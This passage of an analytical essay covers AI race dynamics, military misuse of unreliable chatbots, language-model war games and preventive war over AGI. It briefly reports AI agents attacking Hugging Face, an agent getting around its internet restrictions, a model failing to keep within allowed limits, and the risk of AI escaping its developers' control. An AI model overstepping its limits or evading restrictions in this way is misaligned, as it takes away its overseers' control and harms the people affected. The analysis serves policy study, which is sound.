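| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
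| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

More enmity between teams building AI either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that the best one is weak.

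In every row, the safest condition is the one in which teams do not know how capable they are. A team that knows it is weak rarely wins, so it loses little by dropping its precautions, and stronger teams then drop some of theirs to stay ahead of it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led to unsafe development in a test of a similar game.

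When everybody's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, enmity is 0.5, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team can overtake only by going below 0.2, which would give it a payoff of just under 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.2, so overtaking isn't worth it. Had the leader been any more careful, the second team would have overtaken it. In general, the leader's safety level is

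lead / *e*,

up to a maximum of 1. A leader who is far enough ahead takes every precaution, and one whose rival is right behind takes almost none.

These percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure *μ* or *e* for real companies. Some of the model's assumptions may also make the race look worse than it is. In the model, precautions always slow a team down, but a real company whose AI is unreliable may lose customers or spend months fixing it. The model also allows only one winner, and teams choose their safety level once, so they can't watch each other and respond.

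The model also leaves out some dangers. In the model, teams know exactly how risky their choices are. If real developers disagree about the risk, the one that most underestimates it will take the fewest precautions and so have a better chance of finishing first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even people trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe.

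### What happens when rivals can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant rate *g*, below the firms' top speed of 1. There is no risk while safety research can handle the leading firm's AI. When it cannot, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*.

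If the risk beyond the line is constant, the outcome depends on how that risk compares with two cutoffs. If it is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't keep up an agreement to stay within the line, because each would gain by breaking it. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing all the time is no longer a firm's best choice, even against a rival that never slows down. Between the cutoffs, racing and restraint are both equilibria, so what each firm does depends on what it expects the other to do.

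In an invented example, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, a year of racing raises a firm's own profits by about 30 percent, and a rival's racing lowers them by about 25 percent. Restraint then becomes possible when the risk of disaster exceeds 2.5 percent a year, but constant racing remains an equilibrium until the risk reaches 15 percent. At 10 percent a year, two sensible firms could still race into a disaster that both would have preferred to avoid.

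Information about a rival's progress supports restraint here, the opposite of the effect that Armstrong and his colleagues found. When firms can respond, each stays within the line because the other would see a breach and start racing. If a firm can hide its newest models for long enough, it can build a lead before the other notices. With the same numbers, a risk of 3 percent a year and a discount rate of 10 percent, restraint holds only if new models become public within about six months. This condition matters in practice because leading companies use models internally before releasing them. The two results are compatible because knowing that a rival is close can be dangerous when firms can't make an agreement, but they need that knowledge to enforce one.

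The research institute RAND has published models of a race between the United States and China. The simplest is in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). Each country either develops AGI at a normal pace or accelerates by putting less effort into reducing risks. The first to get AGI receives *A*, the other receives *B*, and both lose *c* if either accelerates. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still finishes first with probability *x*.

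Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 20 percent. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

| What the countries do | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the normal pace | 70 | 70 |
| It accelerates alone | 78 | 58 |
| Only the other accelerates | 42 | 22 |
| Both accelerate | 60 | 40 |

With the lower cost, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and end up with 60 instead of 70. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. With the higher cost, each would rather keep the normal pace if it trusted the other to do the same. This happens when the shared cost exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 18 here.

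Even an enormous shared harm wouldn't rule out a race in this model, because both countries face all of it as soon as one of them accelerates. A country whose rival is already racing can't reduce that harm by being careful. Abraham and her co-authors acknowledge that the risk might be higher when both accelerate than when only one does, in which case caution would help even if the rival were reckless.

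*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents RAND's more recent model. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but sabotage is the better choice for each country, so both choose it. The outcome becomes less stable when Root adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of striking first. Cooperation becomes possible once Root includes shared dangers such as misalignment and misuse.

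In Root's model, the rivals start by harming each other, whereas in the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, each team neglects its own precautions. In both models, a shared danger can restrain the rivals. Root finds that repetition intensifies the competition, but in the repeated version by Abraham's team, it can help the countries cooperate, provided that they gain more in the meantime by keeping the normal pace and that AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. If both sides come to think AGI is only months away, they have little future cooperation left to lose. An agreement would therefore be easier to make early, though it also seems least urgent then.

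### How AI companies have behaved

Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, notes in his contribution to the collection by Kreps and colleagues that by 2025 the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if other companies did. He also reports that outside testers were getting days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months. Brundage accepts that more experience with testing explains some of this change, but attributes part of it to competition.

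Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy on handling dangerous capabilities. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the formula in which the leader's safety level depends on its lead.

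Later that year, though, companies repeatedly slowed down. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI said it would pause most work with its most capable models after another agent got around its internet restrictions. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was allowed to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

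A team in the simplest version of the race would never have paused while its rivals kept working. But most of these pauses lasted only weeks, and they followed incidents that had embarrassed the companies. An AI that ignores its limits is also hard to sell to a bank. A company therefore has selfish reasons to prevent accidents that hurt its own customers and reputation, and the model by Armstrong and his colleagues leaves these reasons out. But the company would suffer only a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe that hurts everyone, so these reasons are much too weak to make it take enough care against one. We would learn more if a company paused for months because of a danger that hadn't yet caused an incident, while a close rival carried on.

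In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. The signatories urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for such a slowdown.

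Signing a letter takes little effort, and critics warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of companies that are already ahead. Still, signing is some evidence of which game the companies think they are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would want its rivals to slow down while it kept going. Leaders who sincerely want everyone to slow down, themselves included, are closer to the column with the higher cost, where the obstacle is trust. We could judge their sincerity by how they respond to a binding rule, but not by their statements.

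### Companies and countries

Competition between companies should be easier to restrain than competition between countries. The US government could impose the same rule on all American companies, but no authority can impose one on both the United States and China. Engineers also move between the companies, and someone at Google would presumably rather see Anthropic succeed than see a disaster, so enmity is well below 1. The United States and China, however, may each regard the other's victory as a threat to its survival. In the table's two-team rows with *μ* at 1 and public capabilities, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increased the risk from 42 to 67 percent.

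Countries would also find it harder to check on each other's AI than on missiles or nuclear plants, which are easier to tell apart from everything else. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two more contributors to the collection, point out that civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets.

Rivalry between companies and rivalry between countries make each other worse. According to Harvard International Review, Altman and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned Congress that regulation would slow American companies and benefit China. A government that accepts this won't use its power to regulate, which is what makes competition between its own companies manageable. Governments also don't fully control the pace of development. American developers decide for themselves when to start a training run, although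 Abraham's team assumes that countries guide their companies' choices. Even if two presidents wanted to slow down, company rivalry alone could therefore still cause a race.

### China may not be racing to AGI

The United States seems to focus more on building leading AI models, while China may put more effort into spreading AI through its economy. Abraham and colleagues mention this possibility among the limitations of their model. If so, the race between the superpowers may be largely the United States hurrying to beat an opponent with a different goal.

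The reply is that a race can start even if only one side intends to race. In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles, so they built more of their own to catch up, even though the United States was already ahead. Similarly, if American leaders believe that China is close to AGI, they may cut precautions regardless of what China is doing. China could also change its plans in response.

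But the objection does weaken the case for hurrying. If a country can do nearly as well by adopting AGI after another builds it, *B* is close to *A*. With *B* at 90 instead of 40, accelerating alone gains a country only 3 points before subtracting the shared cost, so any shared cost above 3 ends the prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks China mostly wants adoption should therefore see more room for an agreement and less need to win.

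### Faster development might be more stable

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the same collection that the most dangerous period comes before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or intend. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A long, uncertain approach to AGI gives countries more time to misjudge each other. A faster one, with enough openness for governments to follow each other's progress, would shorten this period. Once it arrives, AGI might help leaders simulate a crisis and see how a rival would interpret their next move.

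Much of the benefit in this argument comes from openness rather than speed. American officials stopped believing in the missile gap once they had better intelligence, including satellite photographs, and they wouldn't have learned anything about Soviet missiles by building their own faster. Kreps admits that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that reveals its progress can fall behind one that doesn't. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing will promote secrecy, which would make the fast approach as opaque as the slow one.

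Kreps is also writing about war caused by misunderstanding, and gives much less attention to losing control of the AI. Brundage, who does worry about control, thinks competition at this speed is a danger in itself because it rewards companies for cutting corners. Two governments could understand each other, and even agree about how little time they have left for testing, and still both deploy an AI that neither knows how to align.

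### A careful leader or a slower field

Some people at AI companies believe that a developer who cares about safety should stay ahead, since somebody less careful will build AGI if it stops. *Racing to the Precipice* supports this view. In its model, with enmity at 0.5, a leader who is ahead by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.8. If the leader alone pauses until its lead has shrunk to 0.2, it chooses a safety level of only 0.4. A pause by only the most careful company might therefore make a disaster more likely.

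A lead helps only if the developer eventually uses it to take precautions, and there will always be a reason to keep the lead a little longer. Every company can also believe that it is the careful one. If three of five companies speed up to protect the world from the other two, none of them gains a lead and all five have less time for precautions.

A slowdown across the whole field would preserve the leader's advantage and give safety research more time. The model by Armstrong and his colleagues can't measure the benefit of that extra time because it doesn't include safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a slowdown helps by providing that time, because the risk disappears once safety research catches up with the most advanced AI. So the argument for a careful leader works much better against a lone pause than against a joint one. Its defenders can still object that a joint pause will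 never happen. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a typical version of this objection, in which any treaty is nearly impossible to enforce and the winner takes everything. The post rejects the idea that such a race must be a prisoner's dilemma.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the reasons for racing to build *artificial superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people, are also reasons not to race. They start from two assumptions that might persuade the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments act rationally to survive.

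If both assumptions hold, a race increases three dangers. A rival that expects to face a decisive weapon has a reason to start a war while it still can. An AI powerful enough to defeat another country's armed forces might also be powerful enough to escape its developers' control, and a race leaves them less time to prevent that. And if a government wins and keeps control of the AI, its own citizens, courts and parliament couldn't resist that weapon either, which threatens the liberal democracy the government may have been racing to protect.

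Katzke and Futerman conclude that the countries face a *trust dilemma*. Each would rather both hold back than race alone, but each will race if it expects the other to. A promise that both could verify would therefore be enough to prevent a race, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would still be tempted to cheat.

The argument is most persuasive against people who make the strongest claims for superintelligence. Someone who expects AGI to bring a useful but limited economic advantage can reject it, because such an advantage gives a rival little reason to attack, but that person also has less reason to race.

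Whether the dilemma is one of trust depends on how likely a government thinks a disaster is. Suppose that racing while its rival holds back would raise a country's chance of getting superintelligence first from 50 to 80 percent, and that there would be no risk of disaster if both sides held back. We can then use the payoffs from *Racing to the Precipice* to calculate how much risk of disaster a government would accept to race.

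| Enmity | Highest risk of disaster at which racing alone still pays |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 1 | 38% |

These figures fit the warning in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Two governments with the same rival can also face different dilemmas. With enmity at 0.5, a government that puts the risk at 30 percent would welcome an agreement it could verify. One that puts it at 5 percent would still want to race, and Katzke and Futerman would have to convince it that the risk is higher before a promise from its rival made any difference.

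## How unreliable AI could cause a crisis between nuclear powers

Rivalry can also push militaries to adopt unreliable AI long before anyone builds AGI. If a nuclear power's army adopts chatbots quickly for fear of falling behind, one wrong answer could set off a confrontation with another nuclear power. Both the scale argument and the race argument would apply to that system. If CNN's sources are right, a wrong answer nearly caused such a confrontation in the spring of 2026.

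### The Chinese ship

On September 18, 2026, Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described an intelligence report that had circulated across the American military during the war with Iran. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the sequence of events:

1. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest, using intelligence that came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii.
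2. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the format of a standard intelligence report, then sent it out.
4. The military prepared to intercept the ship in the Middle East. Armed personnel got ready to board it, and aircraft took off.
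5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and stopped.

This whole account comes from four people whom CNN doesn't name, and Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* attributes the claim about the armed boarding party to only two of them. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the analyst had used a commercial or government chatbot. The type of chatbot may not matter much, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

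The Pentagon and the Hawaii command didn't respond to CNN. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, didn't immediately respond to questions either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Pentagon has apparently neither confirmed nor denied the story since. Three Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate, but their letter relies on public reports, and the material they released doesn't independently establish what happened, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*.

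One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", but Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* says there isn't enough public evidence to tell whether the operation would have led to a clash. An older case suggests it might not have. In 1993 American intelligence claimed that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found no such chemicals. China was furious and the United States refused to apologize, but nobody fired a shot. Boarding a ship by force in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous than following one, so a serious crisis was possible.

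### How a wrong answer became a military operation

Chatbots make mistakes all the time, but this one caused aircraft to take off. It was plausible, it concerned something officers feared, and it arrived in a format they trusted. They also may not have had much time to check it.

Nuclear cargo is so rare that even a very accurate tool would raise mostly false alarms. If a chatbot examined the manifests of 10,000 ships, recognized the only one carrying parts for nuclear weapons and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others, it would flag about 11 ships. Only one of them, or about 9 percent, would be carrying the parts. The same problem makes OpenAI's count of suicidal users uncertain.

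The officers saw the answer in an ordinary intelligence report, not in a chat window, where they might have known to discount it. If 19 out of 20 such reports are right, a reader who doesn't know where this one came from will reasonably be about 95 percent confident in it. *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Chip, calls this "authority laundering". On that view, the second use of AI did more damage than the first, even though it only changed the format.

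A ship also has to be stopped before it unloads its cargo. CNN didn't report how long the officers thought they had, but several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI is increasing the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts may trust AI too readily.

Fear makes people willing to act on weaker evidence. Let *p* be the probability that the report is true, *L* the loss from ignoring a true report, and *K* the loss from acting on a false one. If there is no time to check, acting looks better than waiting when

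*p* > *K* / (*K* + *L*).

If an officer thinks that letting nuclear parts through would be 20 times as bad as boarding an innocent ship, boarding is the better choice whenever the chance that the report is true exceeds 1/21, or about 5 percent. The officer would then board even after learning that the report was probably false. A quick check is far better than either choice, but it requires time and access to the original intelligence. The Chinese side would also have had to decide, perhaps within minutes, why armed Americans were approaching one of its ships. If both sides used automated systems to interpret each other's moves, a feedback loop like those in financial markets could make the crisis worse.

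### What AI adds to a danger that predates it

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Relations between the two countries were terrible. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and Soviet leaders were worried about an American surprise attack.

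Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches. If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors would probably have wanted radar confirmation too, so a nuclear war might not have followed.

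The danger of war by false alarm clearly predates AI. Everything that made the ship incident dangerous was already present in 1983, and it was worse then, because Petrov had only minutes to decide and the feared outcome was the destruction of his country.

But Petrov had three advantages that the officers in 2026 apparently lacked. He knew the warning came from a machine, and roughly how that machine could fail. He also had radar, which worked differently from the satellites and was unlikely to make the same mistake. Finally, the warning itself looked odd. A chatbot's mistakes tend to look less odd, because it generates text that resembles what people write and can cite genuine intelligence to support a false conclusion. Asking a second chatbot is a poor substitute for radar, because leading models often make the same mistakes.

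AI may also greatly increase the number of false reports. The Soviet Union had only a handful of warning satellites, whereas the Pentagon wants about three million people to have AI tools. Suppose, using invented rates, that one percent of them write one AI-assisted report a week, and one report in 1,000 contains a serious falsehood. That makes 1,560 false reports a year. If checks catch 99.9 percent of these, one or two a year still get through. People write false reports without AI too, but AI makes reports faster to write without making the evidence behind them much faster to check.

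### What went wrong in Minab

On February 28, 2026, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. The reported toll was at least 175 people, about 120 of them children, according to a letter to the Pentagon published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). American investigators think US forces were probably responsible.

The attack's best-documented faults are in the data, although people often cite it as an AI failure. The three senators who wrote about the Chinese ship also mention reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in Minab. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the official target database still listed the building as a naval facility. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a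 digital tool, but nobody had connected that tool to the database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

Accounts differ on whether the commanders received a warning. According to the Los Angeles Times, the analyst's note never reached them. *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, cites CNN as saying that the command ignored a warning that its information was badly out of date. These may have been two different warnings.

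The American military did use AI heavily in this war. Anthropic's Claude, running inside a targeting system called Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Common Dreams reported that House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. Public evidence hasn't settled either question. Planners using the same database could have made the same mistake without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Planners had used outdated maps, and the databases meant to catch such errors listed the embassy at its old address. The bombing caused a crisis between two nuclear powers, though not a war.

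AI could have contributed to the Minab attack just by producing targets faster than people could check them. Checking 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take 21 people a full eight-hour shift, and checking them for an hour each would take 125 people. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's original Maven project, says he could barely find people for targeting jobs even in 2017. He also says there is no excuse for a command that doesn't verify its intelligence.

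### Language models in war games

Militaries might eventually ask AI for advice on responding to a crisis, as well as for information about it. Researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated crises.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had copies of one model run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, which ranged from peace negotiations to a nuclear strike. The team tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without safety training, running each of them ten times in each of three scenarios. It scored every action by severity:

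| Type of action | Points |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Keeping things as they are | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Nonviolent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear attack | 60 |

All five models escalated, even in the scenario that began without a conflict. In that scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. The scores depend partly on how each action is weighted, with one nuclear attack counting as much as 15 acts of posturing. The models tended to build up their armies in response to one another. Nuclear attacks were rare, and the version of GPT-4 without safety training was the most likely to launch them.

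That experiment had no human players to compare with the models. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then gave the same crisis to GPT models. The human and simulated teams made broadly similar choices, but differed substantially in how often they chose particular actions, and some models were more aggressive under certain instructions. The models also simulated people badly. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results, and the simulated advisers agreed with one another far too easily.

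Newer models aren't obviously more restrained. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy researcher at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 one-on-one games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model predicted its opponent's next move, announced its own, and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and no model ever surrendered or made a major concession. All-out nuclear war was rare, and partly caused by accidents Payne built into the game, which randomly made some actions more severe than the player intended.

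These games are weak evidence about how states would behave. The models had only the information the researchers gave them, and nobody could die. Their training data includes novels and strategic theory, in which crises escalate more often than they do in reality. A real president also has to deal with generals, allies and voters, and can ask for another day to think. The researchers also chose the available actions, and if a game offers a dozen ways to attack and gives points for territory, a model that attacks may just be playing to win. Human players have often used nuclear weapons in war games too, but no country has used one in war since 1945.

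Even a long series of reassuring tests may be a poor guide to what an AI adviser will recommend in a real crisis, where there is usually a deadline. Payne found that GPT-5.2 lost all its games against the other models when there was no deadline, but won three quarters of the games with a deadline, by escalating sharply near the end. An army that tested the model only without a deadline would have thought it too cautious. Lamparth's team also found that the advice depended on the choice of model and the wording of its instructions.

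### Why armies adopt AI before they can check it

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "AI Acceleration Strategy" for the Pentagon. A memo promised to give all of the Pentagon's roughly three million soldiers and civilian staff access to leading American models, for secret work as well as unclassified work. Hegseth said the department would remove bureaucratic barriers so that it could lead in military AI. Ynetnews attributes the hurry partly to fear of falling behind China.

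Officials told CNN that different parts of the US military and intelligence agencies use different AI tools under inconsistent safety standards, and that there is no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before acting on it. The government also briefly banned Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models to develop autonomous weapons, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. The Pentagon made deals with several of Anthropic's competitors.

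China has similar ambitions. Its 2019 defense white paper said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, and Chinese military writers expect AI to speed up intelligence work and command decisions. Outsiders know much less about how far this has gone. Recorded Future (2025) studied generative AI in Chinese military intelligence using articles, patent applications and procurement records, which it warns don't necessarily represent official policy.

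Chinese companies advertise tools much like the one in the ship incident. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a firm, Jing'an, that claims to have located more than 100 American warships within days by cross-checking huge amounts of ship and flight data. American officials doubt that such firms can penetrate the military's stealth communications. But a tool that doesn't work as advertised could be more dangerous than one that does, if a Chinese commander trusts it. A false report inside the Chinese military would be much less likely to reach the newspapers, so the absence of known Chinese cases is very weak evidence that there haven't been any.

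An army that checks its intelligence mostly helps itself, since false reports waste its resources and get its own soldiers killed, whereas in models of the race to AGI, a developer that takes precautions helps its rival win. The United States could therefore require better checks without waiting for China to agree. Shen Yi, a cyberspace expert at Fudan University quoted in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), similarly warns against putting speed ahead of verification. But checks take time, and a commander who believes that the rival decides in minutes will be tempted to skip them. Another problem is that neither country can check the other's reports.

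### What human control of nuclear weapons would prevent

On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had said so together. The statement isn't a treaty, and it doesn't define human control or provide a way to verify it.

Neither government appears to have withdrawn the statement, but the American policy behind it has changed. In October 2024, the framework accompanying Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 prohibited agencies from removing people from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The Trump administration has since revoked the memorandum. Congress did pass a statement of policy in December 2024 that AI shouldn't compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out such decisions.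 In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (June 2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. He wants one, and compares the present rivalry to the nuclear competition that preceded the Cuban Missile Crisis.

The Lima statement would be valuable if it kept either country from letting software launch missiles, but it wouldn't have applied to the Chinese ship. People asked the chatbot, sent the report, prepared the operation and then called it off, but they were misinformed. An official with complete authority over nuclear weapons could also make a decision based on a false idea of what was happening. Biden's framework came closer to addressing this problem because it also covered the information that presidents receive.

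Rules about information would have been more useful here. If analysts had been required to label which parts of every intelligence report came from AI and link each important claim to its original source, the officers could have found the mistake before the aircraft took off. Such a rule would slow analysts down a little, and a busy officer could still ignore the label.

AI could also make false alarms less likely. In Minab, an automated comparison of the target list with public maps might have shown that the building was a school, and some targeting experts want such checks. Software could have warned Petrov that the sun, the clouds and a satellite were lined up in a way that could look like a launch. AI that examines satellite images could help inspectors count missile launchers under a future treaty. People can check the answer in each case by looking at the building, the sky or the launcher.

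Detecting an actual nuclear attack is much harder, because there are no real examples for AI to learn from. An army might therefore let AI flag possible false alarms but not raise alarms by itself. Even then, if the software wrongly labeled a real attack a false alarm, the country could lose its chance to respond. Governments can reduce that risk by keeping some of their weapons where a first strike can't destroy them, such as on submarines, so that they can still respond after waiting for someone to check the alarm.

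## Whether fear of falling behind in AI could start a war

Better intelligence would have prevented the near-crisis over the Chinese ship, because the officers were acting on a false report. But two governments that understand each other perfectly can still go to war if one of them expects to be much weaker in a few years. A rival's progress toward AI with general human ability could lead a government to expect this.

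### Why a weakening country might attack now

James Fearon explained this kind of war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so there should normally be some peaceful division that both prefer to fighting. But the division has to last, and a rising country can demand better terms once it is stronger. Nobody can hold it to a promise it made when it was weaker. Fearon calls this a *commitment problem*. The weakening country may attack even if it never expects its rival to attack, because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept.

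A simple version of the argument has two periods, in each of which the countries divide something worth 1. If they fight, the weakening country wins with probability *p*₁ in the first period or *p*₂ in the second. Winning in the first period settles both, and war costs the country *c* for each period it settles. So attacking at once is worth

2*p*₁ − 2*c*.

If the country waits, the most its rival can offer in the first period is 1, which is everything. In the second period, the rival only needs to offer what a war would be worth by then, *p*₂ − *c*. Attacking therefore beats even the most generous peace when

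2*p*₁ − *p*₂ > 1 + *c*.

We can rearrange this as

*p*₁ − *p*₂ > (1 − *p*₁) + *c*,

which means that the coming fall in the country's chance of winning has to be larger than its chance of losing now plus the cost of war.

Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the country would win 80 percent of the time now and 30 percent of the time later.

| Cost of war per period | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting, at best | Better choice |
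|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | Attack |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Wait |

(In the second row, a later war would cost the country more than it could expect to win. It wouldn't fight, so its rival could offer it nothing.)

The two choices are equally good at a cost of 0.3. Nuclear retaliation pushes the cost far above that, even for the winner. The rival's good intentions make no difference in either row, because the weakening country cannot enforce even a sincere promise to share equally in the second period.

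### Why AGI need not exist

A government can only use its own estimate of *p*₂, and that estimate may be wrong. Suppose its chance of winning will fall from 80 percent to 30 percent if its rival's AI works, and stay at 80 percent otherwise. With a war cost of 0.1, attacking is better than waiting if the government believes the AI has more than a 60 percent chance of working. That is true whether the rival is a month from AGI or has a project that will never succeed.

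In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely to stop weapons programs that turned out not to exist. AI would be easier to misjudge than a weapons program, because researchers disagree about whether the models they use every day count as AGI.

Fear of a rising rival often isn't enough to cause an attack, though. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the three countries attacked could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had the bomb, and it considered striking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but held back. These few cases suggest that governments attack preventively mainly when they think they can do so without serious consequences.

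Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AI would lead to war only if it made leaders want to use force and deterrence then failed. He thinks beliefs about AGI matter more than how close it actually is. He adds that a country that already had AGI might attack to preserve its lead, so fear of decline isn't the only possible motive.

Mueller's possible methods of attack range from hacking to assassination, so an attack needn't begin with missiles. The targets he lists include laboratories, chip factories, power supplies, the AI models themselves and the people who work on them. Some of these methods are so cheap that a country might try them even if they would probably fail.

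### What an American strategist proposed

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a report whose lead author, Jacob Stokes, is a former White House official. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without judging how likely that is, and asks how it would affect competition between the United States and China. It identifies five ways:

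- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
- more influence over the information people receive around the world;
- new military capabilities;
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control;
- political effects that follow from the other changes.

Loss of control could hurt the country that builds AGI as well as its rival. CNAS also says that AGI wouldn't automatically bring dominance. To gain wealth and power from it, a country would still need AGI to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and it might sometimes fail to do so.

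The report then considers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. The motive for preventive war should be strongest when one country is about to get AGI, since its rival can still hope to stop it. But the phases may be hard to distinguish if nobody can tell when AGI arrives, and then a government wouldn't know whether it still had time to act.

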